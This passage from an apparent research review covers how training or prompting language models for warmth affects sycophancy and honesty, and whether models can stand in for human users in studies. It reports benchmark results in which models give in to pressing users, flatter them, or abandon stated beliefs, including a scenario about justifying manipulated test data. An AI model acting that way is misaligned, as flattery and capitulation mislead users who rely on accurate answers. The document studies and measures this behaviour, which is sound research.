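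Shi and colleagues' results still show a drawback to uniform warmth. They also trained models to match their tone to the task, for example by being direct about mathematics and warm about emotional problems. These models scored higher than uniformly warm ones in all six comparisons on a test of whether a model stands by its stated beliefs under pressure. With the smaller training set, uniform warmth lowered this honesty score in all three models, from an average of 50 per cent to 35. The SCM treats friendliness and honesty as parts of the same dimension, but here training models to be friendly lowered their honesty scores.

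The experiment was also a poor test of whether warmth increases sycophancy, because the three models already sided with the user on about 95 per cent of the test questions before training, leaving little room for an increase.

Instructing a model to be warm can have similar effects to training it to be warm, though less predictably. Ibrahim and colleagues found smaller and less consistent losses when they requested warmth in a system prompt. Shi and colleagues found that the same kind of prompt lowered GPT-4o mini's general knowledge score from 73.2 to 62.0 per cent. With a small Llama model, the prompt raised the mathematics score from 39.0 to 64.6 per cent but halved the medical reasoning score. Shi and colleagues suspect that the long prompt happened to help the model reason through the mathematics problems.

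### Newer models

Ibrahim and colleagues' five models all date from 2024, and much better ones have replaced them. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In each conversation, a simulated user sent the model five messages and kept pressing for a particular answer. In one scenario, a user worried about a performance review wants help justifying manipulated test data.

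A language model judged the conversations for two kinds of failure. One was giving in to the user without good reason, or flattering them. The other was ignoring or distorting the feelings the user shared, or overriding the user's choices. Pulipaka and colleagues compared how the models behaved normally with how they behaved under a prompt that put accuracy first. They also tried a balanced prompt on four models, which asked for firmness and proportionate warmth. The table shows two of those four models.

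| Model | Prompt | Gave in or flattered | Failed to respond properly to feelings or choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Normal | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Balanced | 24.9% | Under 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Normal | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Balanced | 8.2% | Under 1% |

Recent models therefore still have trouble being kind and firm at once. But the balanced prompt cut sycophancy by about half or more in all four models without making them colder, so the trade-off isn't fixed. The researchers wrote that prompt with their own scoring rules in mind, so it might do less well on other tests.

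The failure rates exaggerate how often models fail in ordinary use, because Pulipaka and colleagues built each scenario twice and, where they could, kept a version that another model had failed. But 94 per cent of the sycophantic failures they identified came after the first reply, so single-question tests would miss most of them.

These experiments changed the models' instructions, not their training, so they don't show whether warmth fine-tuning would make a model from late 2026 less accurate. The 2024 figures may not apply to such a model.

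### Can a language model stand in for the user?

Disclosure experiments are slow and expensive, and asking real people for their medical histories raises ethical problems, so researchers may want to have a language model play the user instead. They could describe thousands of imaginary people to the model, show each one a warm or a cold assistant, and ask what that person would reveal.

*PrivacySIM* tests whether models can predict real people's answers. It contains 9,400 answers that 1,000 people gave in five earlier studies of privacy and AI. Nine models received information about each person, such as their experience with chatbots and their general attitude to privacy, and predicted how that person had answered questions about sharing data. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 40.4 per cent of the time. Random guessing on a five-point scale would be right about 20 per cent of the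 time.

Information about a person's experience and attitudes raised average accuracy by only 3.3 points over a prompt with no information about the person. Attitudes to privacy tended to be a worse guide than experience with AI, which fits the gap between what people say about privacy and what they do. The models did worst with experienced AI users, possibly because the models treated experience as a sign that people share freely. Accuracy barely improved with larger models, longer reasoning or an instruction to weigh costs and benefits as privacy calculus theory describes.

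The scoring was strict, since on most questions a prediction of "rarely" counted as wrong if the person had answered "sometimes". A model could fail this test and still get the average for a large group about right. But the participants' answers came from questionnaires, so even a perfect score would not show what they would type in a conversation.

Simulated users would also need to form impressions of warmth and competence as people do. In *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, Lerman and Dover (2025) compared five models with human participants. The models and participants read descriptions of people, such as a manager or a babysitter, who were high or low in competence, benevolence and integrity. They then decided how much to trust each person, for instance by choosing how many hours to leave children with the babysitter.

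Models and people mostly agreed on the direction of each effect, but the models reacted much more strongly. When a manager was competent rather than incompetent, the models' ratings rose by 3.58 points on average and people's by 1.57. People showed a strong halo effect, while the models kept the three qualities more separate. The models generally gave benevolence more weight than people did.

An experiment with simulated users would therefore probably overestimate the effects of personas and kind words, and underestimate how competent a warm assistant seems. In the formula, b would be too high and s too low.

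Language models do seem to reproduce the mixed stereotypes of groups that the SCM describes. In *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (2026), six models rated people from 34 regions. All six tended to rate the groups they saw as warmer as less competent, with correlations between warmth and competence from −0.16 to −0.56, five of them statistically significant. This resembles the trade-off in human stereotypes, which the models may have learned from human writing. These ratings don't show how a user would react to a single assistant.

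Matching people's overall judgements isn't enough either. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, asked five models about a doctor who either kept quiet about fraudulent billing or reported it. The models broadly agreed with people about when the doctor's moral character was better. But every model rated the doctor as keener to help others when he or she reported the fraud, by 0.65 to 3.52 points on a six-point scale, while people saw no such difference. Overall, the models attributed less hostility and self-interest to the doctor than people did.

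Warmth is a judgement about motives, so if models are generally too charitable, a simulated user will see goodwill in a friendly assistant where a real user might see a sales technique.

Studies of simulated participants often report the correlation between models' and people's average ratings, which can hide differences in the size of an effect. Suppose people would reveal 3, 4 and 5 facts to a cold, a neutral and a warm assistant, and simulated users would reveal 1, 4 and 7. The correlation is 1, but the simulation triples the effect of warmth. Wu and Dreher cite a comparison across 156 experiments in which models often exaggerated effects. The models were also worse at reproducing interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another. An example would be warmth increasing disclosure only when the assistant also seems competent.

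Unlike a real user, a simulated user has no salary to reveal and nothing to lose by revealing it, so the account of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable doesn't apply to a model predicting what someone else would type.

Language models are more useful for labelling text, as when Zhan and colleagues used one to find personal details in transcripts. *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (2025) compared three models' labels for warmth and competence with those of two trained human raters. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the raters on 98.55 per cent of warmth labels and 97.04 per cent of competence labels. GPT-4o agreed with them on 86.55 per cent for warmth and 65.19 per cent for competence. The comparison excluded every text on which the two raters disagreed, so the models would probably do worse on the ambiguous replies that make up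 much of an ordinary conversation.
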